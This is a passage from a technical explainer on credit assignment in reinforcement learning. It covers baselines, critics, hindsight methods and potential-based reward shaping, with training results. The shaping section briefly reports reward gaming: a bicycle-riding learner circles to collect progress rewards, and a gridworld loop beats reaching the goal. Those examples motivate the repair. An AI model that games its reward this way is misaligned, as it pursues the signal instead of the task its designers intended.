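Compared with RLOO, shrinkage reduced gradient variance by 11%, 17%, 32% and 67% in four training runs. Accuracy on mathematics tests rose by 2.3% to 5.5% in relative terms. Zeng and colleagues also trained a small model on school-level word problems, five times with each baseline. Averages over the whole batch worked slightly better than RLOO and GRPO with two attempts per problem, but worse with eight. Shrinkage performed best with two, four and eight attempts, beating the next best baseline by less than one percentage point each time.

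The optimal token baseline, which Li and colleagues published in February 2026, corrects for differences in gradient size. For token t it is

bₜ = Σᵢ Rᵢ · Wᵢₜ / Σᵢ Wᵢₜ

where Rᵢ is the reward of attempt i and Wᵢₜ is the total squared length of its X's up to token t. This resembles the formula for b*, but uses only the part of the text written so far. To avoid computing extra gradients, the method replaces each squared length with

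1 − 2·π(chosen token) + Σ π(token)²

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is close to zero when the model was almost certain of the token it wrote, and 0.5 when it chose between two equally likely tokens. Attempts with many uncertain tokens therefore count for more in the baseline.

Tokens in the same attempt can now have different advantages, but these differences reflect the model's uncertainty, not whether a token helped. Each attempt also contributes to its own baseline, which causes a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Unlike the bias from GRPO's group average, this bias may change the update's direction as well as its length.

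On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 30.3% with this baseline, compared with 25.3% for GRPO and 24.4% for RLOO. A 7-billion-parameter model that could run Python code reached 28.1%, compared with 18.5% for GRPO. A simpler method that filters out invalid attempts reached 26.7%, so much of the second gain may not require the baseline. These are all the best scores reached during training, so they don't show any later decline. The baseline performed about as well with 4 attempts per problem as with 32, and used roughly two-thirds fewer tokens.

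Li, Lan and Qi address a different problem that arises when the policy has changed since an earlier reference version. Their baseline is the group average plus twice the covariance between the reward and the change in each answer's log-probability. This reduced gradient variance by 25% to 35%.

### Paying workers by comparison

Employers can use the same kind of subtraction. Suppose several salespeople sell the same product, and each person's output is the sum of their effort, their own luck, and luck they all share, such as the state of the market. If an employer pays each person for their output minus the average output of the others, the shared luck cancels out. The reward for effort stays the same, because one person's effort doesn't change the others' output. Economists call this relative performance pay.

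In the earlier pay model, with r = 2 and c = 1, suppose that shared luck accounts for 0.8 of the total variance of 1:

| Pay depends on | Variance from luck | Best slope | Surplus per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own output | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Own output minus one colleague's | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Own output minus the average of many colleagues' | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The comparison lowers the risk premium, so the employer can offer stronger incentives. But it does harm if the workers share no luck, because subtracting one colleague's output then doubles the variance and lowers the best incentive slope to 0.2.

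For a learner, the difficulty of a problem plays the part of shared luck, since it affects every attempt at that problem. The match extends to shrinkage. With only a few colleagues to compare with, the employer should subtract only part of their average, namely the fraction

shared variance / (shared variance + noise in the colleagues' average)

This has the same form as s/(s + v), the weight that shrinkage gives to a problem's own average in a large batch.

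A tournament is a cruder comparison that depends only on rank. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1979) studies two workers who compete for fixed prizes. The gap between the prizes provides the incentive, and it has to be wider when luck matters more, because extra effort then does less to improve the chance of winning. GRPO with two attempts per problem is also such a tournament. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the better attempt +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference between their rewards.

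Lazear and Rosen show that if workers are risk-neutral, a tournament produces the same effort as paying for each unit of output. Comparing workers is then worthwhile only if ranks are cheaper to observe than output. A learner is also risk-neutral about its reward, but a baseline can still reduce the number of episodes it needs a hundredfold.

Comparing workers with one another also gives them reasons to behave badly. They can gain by making a colleague's output worse, or by agreeing that nobody will work hard. A high performer may also share a bonus with a low performer in return for the same favour later, according to *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a survey of the economic theory. The survey finds that employers should lean towards collective pay when workers can help, sabotage or collude with one another.

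Separate attempts by a language model usually can't do any of this, because the model produces each one without seeing the others, and no attempt can change another's reward.

This protection disappears when the reward depends on the whole group, for example when a designer adds a bonus for answers that differ from the others. The other attempts' rewards then depend on attempt k, so their average is no longer a valid baseline. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that the average update, apart from its overall scale, follows

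(own reward) − (total effect on the other attempts' rewards)/(N − 1)

When an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, the correct update would add the answer's full effect on the others' rewards. RLOO and GRPO without the division by σ instead penalize an answer for raising the others' rewards, because those rewards are part of the baseline they subtract. With two attempts, both receive the same bonus for being different from each other, so the subtraction cancels it entirely.

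Gao and colleagues tested this on survey questions, where the model was supposed to reproduce the spread of human opinion. With two attempts per question, GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer and raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected method that credits each answer with its contribution to the group's total reward lowered the error to 0.08.

### Baselines can change where learning ends

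Noise can lead a learner to the wrong policy as well as slow it down. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020; published at a conference in 2021) compared baselines with the same gradient variance. Variance depends on a baseline's squared distance from the best baseline, b*, so b* + 1/2 and b* − 1/2 give equally noisy gradients.

In the main example, the policy chose between three options with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and started with less than a 1% chance of choosing the best one. The learner used natural policy gradient, a variant of the policy gradient that makes larger updates for rare actions. All 15 runs with the higher baseline ended at the best option. Some runs with the lower baseline settled on the option worth 0.7, as did some with b* itself, even though b* had the least noise.

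A low baseline reinforces almost anything the policy tries. If b is below 0.7, choosing the second-best option makes the policy more likely to choose it again, and the policy may stop trying the best option before learning how good it is. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 reinforces only the best option. Chung and colleagues prove that such a baseline leads the policy to the best option with probability 1, even though it has higher variance than b*, which can fail to do so. The earlier formula for the best step doesn't account for this effect because it covers only a single update, and each update also changes what the policy will try next.

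Larger steps made the problem worse. With two options worth 1 and 0 and a fixed baseline of −1, the share of runs that ended at the worse option rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased. The problem also appeared in a simulated grid of four rooms, where a policy with a low baseline got stuck and reached none of the three goals. Higher baselines led to more reward but kept the policy from settling fully on the best route.

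The proofs concern very simple tasks and mostly natural policy gradient. With two options, ordinary policy gradient eventually finds the better one, though it can stay near the worse one for a long time. All 15 runs that subtracted the expected reward, the usual baseline, reached the best option. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that natural policy gradient with this baseline converges to the best policy, and attributed the baseline's benefit more to less aggressive updates than to lower variance.

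In language-model training, noise may also contribute to sudden collapse. Li and colleagues describe models that improved for hundreds of updates before the gradient suddenly grew and their scores fell sharply. Gradient variance was high when the gradient grew, but the two are correlated partly because noise increases the measured size of a gradient. Stronger evidence is that replacing the group average with the optimal token baseline prevented collapse, even with four attempts per problem.

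Another possible cause of the instability is a mismatch between the policy that generates the attempts and the one that training updates. Correcting for this mismatch helped on problems without tools but did not prevent instability when the model could run code. The new baseline both reduced the variance and kept the mismatch small, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of variance.

Accumulated noise may also make a model's answers less varied, according to *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026). In its experiments, variance-reducing methods such as RLOO and GRPO slowed this loss, although the runs eventually reached similar rewards on the training problems.

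## Critics and hindsight: dividing one result among many actions

A single baseline for the whole episode gives every action the same multiplier. A learner can assign credit more accurately if it can track how the chance of success changed during the episode. The value function, V(s), is the expected final reward if the policy continues from state s. With a pass/fail reward, this is the probability of success from that state.

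The learner trains a model, called the critic, to estimate these values. After each episode, training moves the critic's prediction at each state in it towards the reward the episode earned. If 70% of the episodes that pass through similar states succeed, a prediction of 0.7 gives the smallest average squared error.

### From one reward to one signal per action

Suppose a language model answers a question in four actions with the help of a search tool. The critic predicts its chance of success before and after each action:

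| Action | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches for the topic | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 2. Opens an irrelevant page | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 3. Searches again with better terms | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| 4. Gives the right answer | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |

The change in the last column is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. For the action at step t it is

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at that step. With an outcome reward, rₜ is zero until the last action, and V is zero once the episode is over. The last action here has a TD error of 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2.

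The four TD errors add up to 0.5, which is the final reward of 1 minus the 0.5 that the critic predicted at the start. The predictions in between cancel out because each is added once and subtracted once. The TD errors therefore divide the gap between the actual and the expected result among the actions. With an exact critic, an action's TD error equals its advantage on average, and does so every time if the action has only one possible consequence.

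In the earlier task with H yes/no choices, a perfect critic removes the noise completely. After t choices, k of them right, the expected final reward is

V = (k + (H − t)/2) / H

A right choice raises this value by 1/(2H), and a wrong one lowers it by the same amount. Since X is ±0.5 with the same sign, the product of the TD error and X is 1/(4H) either way. This equals the average update that REINFORCE takes thousands of episodes to estimate. Every episode gives the same, correct update, so the noise scale is zero.

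This critic is hard to obtain, though. Its prediction rises only when a choice is right, so it already contains all the right answers, and the learner would need about a hundred varied episodes to work them out. In practice, a critic helps because it keeps what it has learned from one update to the next, whereas REINFORCE discards each batch after using it.

### Leaning on the critic more or less

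An imperfect critic can give an action the wrong credit, so a learner may not want to rely on TD errors alone. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, set out a formula that lets a designer choose how much to rely on them. With later rewards counting as much as earlier ones, the estimated advantage is

Aₜ = δₜ + λ·δₜ₊₁ + λ²·δₜ₊₂ + …

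where λ lies between 0 and 1. It is easiest to compute backwards from the last action. With λ = 0.9, the last action in the search example has an advantage of 0.2, the third 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.68, the second −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.68 = 0.31, and the first 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.38.

| Action | λ = 0 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches for the topic | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 2. Opens an irrelevant page | −0.30 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
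| 3. Searches again with better terms | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 4. Gives the right answer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before the action. Opening the irrelevant page therefore gets a positive advantage in an episode where the model recovers from it. This error averages out over many episodes. If the model succeeds 30% of the time after opening that page, the action gets +0.4 in 30% of episodes and −0.6 in the other 70%, which averages −0.3. With λ = 0, the learner gets −0.3 from a single episode.

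But the critic may be wrong. Suppose the page contains a useful link that the critic doesn't account for, and the true chance of success after opening it is 70%. With λ = 0, the action still gets −0.3 in every episode, although its true advantage is +0.1, so averaging over more episodes doesn't help. With λ = 1, it gets +0.4 in 70% of episodes and −0.6 in 30%, which averages +0.1. Using the final reward corrects the critic's mistake on average, but makes the individual estimates noisier.

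In the task with a hundred choices, a perfect critic gives a noise scale of 0 at λ = 0, about 4 at λ = 0.9 and 49.5 at λ = 1. Even at λ = 1, the noise scale is half the 99 that remains after subtracting the expected reward, because the critic removes the noise from earlier choices.

Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance, because a learner with a biased gradient may settle on a poor policy however many episodes it runs. In their method, setting λ below 1 causes bias only when the critic is inaccurate. Discounting later rewards, which their full formula also allows, causes bias even with a perfect critic. They used the method to teach simulated two-legged robots to run and stand up, which took the equivalent of one to two weeks of real time.

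With a fixed λ, the final reward has less influence on the first action's advantage in longer episodes. Its weight in an episode of H actions is λ^(H−1), which at λ = 0.9 is 0.73 for four actions but less than a billionth for 200. In the longer episode, the result affects the first action's advantage almost entirely through the critic. Wei and colleagues avoid this by setting λ = 1 − 1/(α·H). For long episodes, the weight is then about 0.00005 for α = 0.1, 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5, regardless of length.

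### When bias costs more than noise

Let b be the bias, the difference between the average gradient estimate and the true gradient. If V now stands for the variance of a one-episode estimate and B for the batch size, then

average squared error = |b|² + V/B

The expected squared error of a gradient estimate is V/B + |b|², where V is the variance of a single sample's estimate, B is the batch size and b is the bias. The two terms add because the random errors average to zero. A larger batch shrinks V/B but leaves |b|² unchanged, so a critic that lowers the variance from V₁ to V₂ and adds a bias b reduces the squared error only when the batch is smaller than (V₁ − V₂)/|b|².

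Wei and colleagues compare directions instead, since common update rules largely ignore the gradient's length. They call the cosine of the angle between the average estimate and the true gradient the alignment, c. With v as the noise scale, the earlier approximation for the expected cosine becomes

c / √(1 + v/B)

However large the batch, this cannot exceed c. The batch size at which a critic-free method overtakes one with a critic is

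B* = (c₂²·v₁ − c₁²·v₂) / (c₁² − c₂²)

where c₁ and v₁ belong to the critic-free method and c₂ and v₂ to the method with a critic. Suppose, for illustration, that the critic-free method has perfect alignment and a noise scale of 4,000, while the critic lowers the alignment to 0.8 and the noise scale to 500. With 128 episodes the expected cosines are 0.18 without the critic and 0.36 with it. The two methods draw level at about 5,700 episodes, and with 100,000 the critic-free method is ahead by 0.98 to 0.80.

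### More than 1,200 training runs

In November 2026, Wei and colleagues tested this account in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They compared GRPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that trains a critic. The two methods used the same update rule and differed only in how they calculated advantages.

In the two simulated control tasks described earlier, Pendulum and HalfCheetah, batches ranged from 4 to 65,536 episodes, with five runs per configuration. For mathematics, a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 10,000 problems, with batches of 4 to 4,096 and three runs per configuration. In the third setting, a model with 4 billion parameters ran commands in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns. It trained with batches of 128, 512 and 2,048, with only one run per configuration.

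The table gives the smallest batch size at which GRPO was ahead of PPO or level with it, and remained so at every larger size tested. "Ahead" means leading by more than twice the standard error of the difference.

| Task | Heavy reliance on critic (α = 0.1) | Moderate (α = 0.5) | Light (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | Ahead from 4 | Ahead from 4 | Ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | Ahead from 256 | Ahead from 1,024 | Ahead from 1,024 |
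| Pendulum, 200 actions | Ahead at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 actions | Ahead from 16 | Ahead from 16 | Ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 actions | Ahead from 4,096 | Level at 16,384 | Never caught up |
| HalfCheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | Never caught up | Never caught up |
| Mathematics | Ahead from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
| Terminal | Not tested | Level at 2,048 | Level at 2,048 |

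The critic usually helped when batches were small. On mathematics, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16. On the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, but with batches of 2,048 all the methods were within 0.6 points of one another.

GRPO needed larger batches at longer horizons. In Pendulum, its crossover batch size against the PPO version that relied most on its critic rose from 4 episodes to 256 and then to 65,536 as the horizon grew. This is consistent with the noise scale growing with the horizon, since reducing noise helps more when there is more of it. Only the control tasks isolate this effect, because the two language-model settings differ in much more than length.

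Wei and colleagues also measured the gradients directly, using about two million episodes to establish the true direction at each checkpoint. In HalfCheetah, PPO's gradients were less aligned with the true direction than GRPO's in every comparison from update 500 on, and PPO's noise scale was lower in 66 of 90. Relying heavily on the critic reduced alignment more as training went on. The cosine formula predicted the measured values with a median error of 0.003.

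Much of the critic's benefit seems to come from something other than TD errors. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline for each state, scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of PPO with light reliance at every batch size.

The critic takes extra computing time, which was worthwhile only in training runs that used less compute overall. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 episodes per update performed about as well as GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of preparatory training for the critic, which several runs shared. Even with all of that training included, PPO would use less than half as much compute as GRPO. With 2,048 episodes per update, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

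The critics also received the reference solution or the grading tests, which the policy did not. On mathematics, a critic without this information explained much less of the variation in results near the end of an answer, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by at most 0.9 points.

### Restarting from the middle

Critics can be poor judges of language. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, found that PPO's critics barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps in mathematical solutions. Their replacement estimates each value by trying it out:

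1. The model writes a solution, and the program divides it into reasoning steps.
2. At the start of every step, the program feeds the solution so far back to the model, which finishes it K times.
3. The share of these continuations that reach the right answer is the estimated value at that point.
4. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets this advantage.

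The resulting gradient is unbiased even with one continuation per step, and more continuations make it less noisy. The model doesn't train on the continuations, which are used only to estimate values.

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, with 64 training attempts per problem for every method. VinePPO scored higher than PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Its updates took longer, but VinePPO passed the other methods' best scores in as little as a third of the total time. At the same accuracy on the training problems, it also did better than PPO on new problems. Most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success.

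Restarting takes a lot of sampling, and in the task with a hundred choices, using that sampling for ordinary episodes would reduce the variance more. With K continuations from every point, the variance for a single episode is 100/K times the squared signal, so 16 continuations reduce it to about six times. Those continuations involve as many choices as 800 complete episodes, and averaging 800 ordinary episodes with a simple baseline would reduce the variance to about an eighth of the squared signal. Restarts take less computation for language models than this comparison implies, because continuations require only text generation and no parameter updates, and because a solution has far fewer reasoning steps than tokens.

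When a task involves more than text, restarting also means restoring the environment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang's 2026 survey of 69 papers) notes that resetting a browser session or a software sandbox can take seconds to minutes. A method called GiGPO avoids this by finding attempts that happen to pass through the same state and comparing the actions that followed. It needs no critic or restarts, but it depends on states recurring.

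Researchers don't yet know whether a fixed budget is better used for more attempts with crude credit or fewer with precise credit. The survey of work up to July 2026 found no paper that answers this systematically. Zhang conjectures that precise credit becomes more worthwhile as episodes get longer, and the later results on critics and horizons also suggest this.

### Redistributing the return

An older approach turns credit assignment into a prediction problem. *RUDDER* (2018) trains a neural network with a memory, called an LSTM, to read an episode step by step and predict its total reward. The credit for a step is the change in the prediction:

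credit for step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

The learner then uses these credits as immediate rewards. They resemble TD errors, but the network has a memory of the whole episode so far, so it can connect a late reward with an early action that the current state does not reflect.

On one test task, RUDDER's average learning time hardly changed as the delay before the reward grew from 10 to 50 steps. With the 50-step delay, a Monte Carlo method, which averages complete returns, took almost seven times as long as it did with the 10-step delay, and about 19 times as long as RUDDER. Results varied widely between the 100 trials. RUDDER also needs a second model, which has to predict returns accurately before the credit it assigns is of much use.

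*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors. Some fit a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the total, much like the regression of Efroni and colleagues. Another divides the total evenly among the steps. For language agents, SPA-RL trains a small network to estimate progress towards the goal and credits each step with the increase in that estimate. According to Zhang, this adds very little computing time.

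### Judging actions in hindsight

A critic looks forward from an action to its likely result. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) works backwards from the result and asks how likely the action is, given what happened later. For a pass/fail reward, Bayes's rule connects the two. If the policy takes action a with probability π(a), and a share h(a) of the successful episodes from that state contain it, then

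advantage of a = P(success) · (h(a)/π(a) − 1)

In the earlier example with options A and B at even odds, half of all episodes succeed, and 60% of the successful ones use A. A's advantage is therefore 0.5 × (0.6/0.5 − 1) = 0.1, which equals its success rate of 0.6 minus the average of 0.5. An action that makes no difference is as common among the successes as it is overall, so it gets no credit. Under REINFORCE, it would receive positive or negative credit depending on luck.

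If the learner gets h(a) by counting, its estimate is the same as if it had averaged the results of each action. Any gain has to come from a model of h that generalizes to similar situations, and such a model proved difficult to build. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported that the method was still largely theoretical and had been tested only on very simple problems with few states.

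Language makes counting useless, because a model rarely writes the same sentence in the same situation twice. Jiang and colleagues group actions by meaning:

1. A small encoder model turns each action, together with its state, into a point in space, so that similar actions lie close together.
2. The program compares the cloud of points from all attempts with the cloud from successful attempts, and works out the cheapest way to move one onto the other.
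3. This calculation also yields a score for every point. Scores are higher where successes are concentrated, and nearby points must have similar scores.
4. The learner mixes these step scores with GRPO's usual advantage for the whole attempt.

Sharing scores between similar actions introduces some bias but bounds the variance. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method averaged about 44% on seven question sets that required searching, compared with 40.5% for PPO and 39.5% for GRPO. In TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, it succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 89% for PPO and 87% for GRPO. Calculating the scores added about 0.8% to the time per update.

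One version uses a fixed collection of successes that the original model produced before training. It can therefore learn even when every current attempt fails, though someone has to collect those successes first. Both versions measure how closely behaviour resembles successful behaviour, so a habit that accompanies success without causing it can also earn credit.

A language model can also judge its own actions. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the model's own reasoning to assess each step after the fact, without a critic or outside model. The paper acknowledges that small models may judge imprecisely and that showing a model the outcome puts it in a slightly unfamiliar situation. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), estimating hindsight probabilities usually takes an additional model or an extra pass through the policy.

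*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses written feedback to assign credit. A second language model reads what happened after an action and writes advice for that moment. The program adds the advice to the policy's instructions and measures how the probability of each action changes. Actions that become more probable get a positive advantage.

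In a simple game where the player must fetch a key and open a door, this method estimated advantages about as accurately from 10 episodes as averaging outcomes did from 1,000. On four tasks in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, it needed about a tenth as many environment actions as PPO with a language model of similar size. It still worked on one of those tasks when 30% of the feedback was wrong.

The comparison somewhat favors the method. It used advice from GPT-4o mini, a stronger model that PPO didn't have, and the PPO policy started from a different language model. The trained policy did outperform GPT-4o mini itself, so it wasn't just copying that model's advice. The method takes fewer actions in the environment but makes many more calls to language models. It also needs a list of all possible actions, so its current form can't handle free-form text.

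Results like these are hard to compare across papers. Zhang examined 42 credit-assignment papers in full and found that only 19 gave the competing methods the same model, data and budget. Ten repeated the training to see how much results varied, and 21 reported no measure of uncertainty.

### What a log can't reveal

A more basic difficulty is that an episode shows only what followed the action the agent took, not what would have followed an alternative. Zhang shows that if a learner restores the exact state before an action, tries both that action and an alternative, and continues in the same way after each, the average difference in final reward is an unbiased estimate of the action's contribution. The estimate applies only to that alternative and that way of continuing.

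Feeding the same text back to a model may not restore the exact state, because the model's internal state can differ slightly and the text doesn't return files, web pages or other users to how they were. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much they differ even when nothing is deliberately changed.

Without restoring the state, a log may not even reveal whether an action helped or hurt. In the survey's counterexample, the log shows the same text before every action, the agent chooses action 0 or 1, and every episode earns a reward of 1. A fair coin toss, Z, is missing from the log, and the agent's action always equals Z. The survey leaves the unseen results abstract, but two simple worlds fit its description:

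| Coin toss Z | Action taken | Reward | Reward for the other action, world 1 | Reward for the other action, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world 1, action 1 always succeeds and action 0 succeeds half the time, so choosing 1 instead of 0 raises the expected reward by 1/2. In world 2, the same choice lowers it by 1/2. The two worlds produce identical logs, so no method that uses only the text, actions and rewards can distinguish them.

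The example depends on the agent's action being linked to something the log leaves out. A policy that chooses at random, with probabilities based only on its recorded input, breaks this link. In world 1, its choices would be independent of the coin toss, and the log would record action 0 failing half the time. This is why REINFORCE stays unbiased even when the policy observes only part of its environment.

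The danger is greater when the logs from other agents are incomplete, or when a language model predicts how an episode would have gone. C3, a method from 2026, replaces one turn with a default and has a language model estimate the rest of the episode. Zhang treats such scores as a model's predictions unless someone has checked them against real restarts.

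## Shaping: rewarding progress without changing the goal

Shaping changes the reward itself by adding a bonus whenever the learner makes progress, whereas baselines and critics change only how the learner uses the reward. The bonus gives the learner something to learn from before its first success, but a badly chosen bonus can teach it the wrong behaviour.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around the starting point, because it received a reward on part of every circle and no penalty on the rest.

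The lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) uses four positions in a row to show how rewarding progress can change the goal. The learner loses 1 for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal from the last position. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back then gains 1 each time, so a learner that does this forever earns more than one that collects the 100. If a step back also takes away the 3, the round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

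### A bonus that the learner pays back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be a guess at how close the state is to success. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

bonus = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward that arrives one step later. With γ = 1, later rewards count in full. Ng and his co-authors proved that adding this bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that no other kind of bonus can guarantee this unless the designer knows more about the task.

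To see why this works, suppose a software agent tries to fix a bug in three actions: it looks for the fault, writes a fix and submits it. The potential is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 once the agent has found the fault, 0.8 once it has written a plausible fix, and 0 when the episode ends. The outcome reward is 1 if the program then works, and γ = 1.

| Action | Success | Failure after good progress | Failure without progress |
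|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks for the fault | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
| 2. Writes a fix | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |
| 3. Submits it | 1 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0 + 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 |
| Total | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Outcome reward alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every total is 0.2 lower than the outcome reward. The potentials in the middle cancel because the learner gains each one on entering a state and loses it on leaving. For an episode of H actions, what remains is

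total bonus = γ^H·Φ(end) − Φ(start)

With Φ(end) = 0, the total shaping reward is −Φ(start), which the learner's actions can't affect. The expected reward of every policy therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

The proof requires the potential to return to zero at the end of each episode. If the failed fix kept its potential of 0.8, that episode would total 0.6, and the learner could earn reward by getting close without succeeding. When γ = 1, the final potential can be any number, as long as it is the same for every episode. When γ is below 1, it must be zero, because otherwise γ^H·Φ(end) would depend on the length of the episode.

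For tasks that never end, the proof is that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action in that state stays the same.

The bonus works like a wage advance. A salesperson might receive part of a commission when a client agrees to a meeting and more when the client asks for a contract, then repay all of it when the deal closes or falls through. The advances don't change the final commission, so the incentive to close deals stays the same. When γ is below 1, the repayment includes interest, because the learner receives γ·Φ(s′) on entering a state and gives back Φ(s′) one step later. In the earlier economic model, such an advance would not reduce the risk premium, because the worker's final pay is just as uncertain.

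### When the bonus speeds up learning

If shaping doesn't change the total reward, it can help a learner only by providing rewards earlier. How much it helps depends on which rewards the learner uses to judge an action.

If Φ equals the value function of the current policy, the shaped reward for a step is r + γ·V(s′) − V(s). This is the TD error, which on average equals the action's advantage, so the learner can judge each action by its immediate shaped reward. But if the learner credits every action with the whole episode's total, as REINFORCE does, the bonuses sum to −Φ(start), and shaping helps no more than subtracting Φ(start) as a baseline.

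The table illustrates the difference by comparing the noise scale for two potentials on the task with a hundred yes/no choices. One potential is the fraction of the hundred choices that the policy has got right so far, and the other is the exact value function.

| Rewards used to judge an action | Φ = fraction right so far | Φ = value function |
|---|---|---|
| The whole episode's | 10,099 | 99 |
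| This step's and all later ones | 3,433 | 49.5 |
| This step's only | 1 | 0 |

The first potential measures progress perfectly, but it has no effect in the top row because the starting value being subtracted is zero. In the bottom row, it removes nearly all of the noise.

Judging an action only by the reward at its own step is safe here because no choice affects any other. In general, an inaccurate potential misleads a learner that judges actions this way, just as an inaccurate critic does. The 1999 theorem doesn't rule this out because it is about total reward. Generalized advantage estimation lets a designer choose a point between judging an action by its own step and judging it by the total reward that follows.

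The ideal potential for finding the best policy is that policy's value function. As Klassen notes, every state then has an optimal value of zero under the shaped reward, so the best action in each state has an expected reward of zero and any worse action has a negative expected reward. Nobody has this function before training, but a rough guess may be possible. For a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and every step gives a reward of −1, Ng and his co-authors divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 and used the negative of the result as the potential. When the agent also had to collect numbered flags in order, their potential rose with the number of flags collected.

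### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for many learners the bonus does the same job as a better starting point. The proof concerns Q-learning, which stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, the learner moves this estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The error it corrects is

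r + γ·max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Shaping adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to a learner's temporal-difference error. A learner without shaping has the same two terms in its error if each of its initial estimates is raised by the potential of its state, because Q(s′, ·) then includes Φ(s′) and Q(s, a) includes Φ(s). Suppose Φ rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in a step with no reward, γ is 1, and the shaped learner's estimates start at zero. Both learners have an error of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which comes from the bonus for the shaped learner and from the initial estimates for the other.

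The two learners therefore make identical updates from identical experience. They also act alike, as long as they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state, because Φ(s) raises those estimates equally. Wiewiora extends the result to several related methods and suggests that, for tasks with separate, countable states, a programmer should set the starting estimates instead of changing the reward.

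Seen this way, a potential is a guess that experience gradually replaces, and a bad guess can slow learning. If the starting estimates are too low, a learner may need exponentially many steps to find a goal for the first time. Estimates that start too high make it try everything that might be good, and in deterministic tasks it finds a goal in polynomial time. The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy doesn't cover how long the learner takes to find it.

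Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, worked out how much learning time a good guess of each state's value can save. Their learner explores by optimism, overestimating the value of actions it has rarely tried. It also has a rough guess Ṽ of the best possible value from each state, and knows a factor β such that the true value never exceeds β·Ṽ. It reduces its optimism where Ṽ is small and caps its value estimates at β·Ṽ.

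The limit can rule out large parts of a task. If β is 1.5 and Ṽ is 0.4 for everything behind a certain door, nothing there can be worth more than 0.6. A learner that can earn 0.8 elsewhere soon stops opening the door, and never has to explore the rooms that lie behind it. The main term in the bound on lost reward over T episodes is, apart from logarithms,

H · β · Ṽmax · √(remaining states · actions · T)

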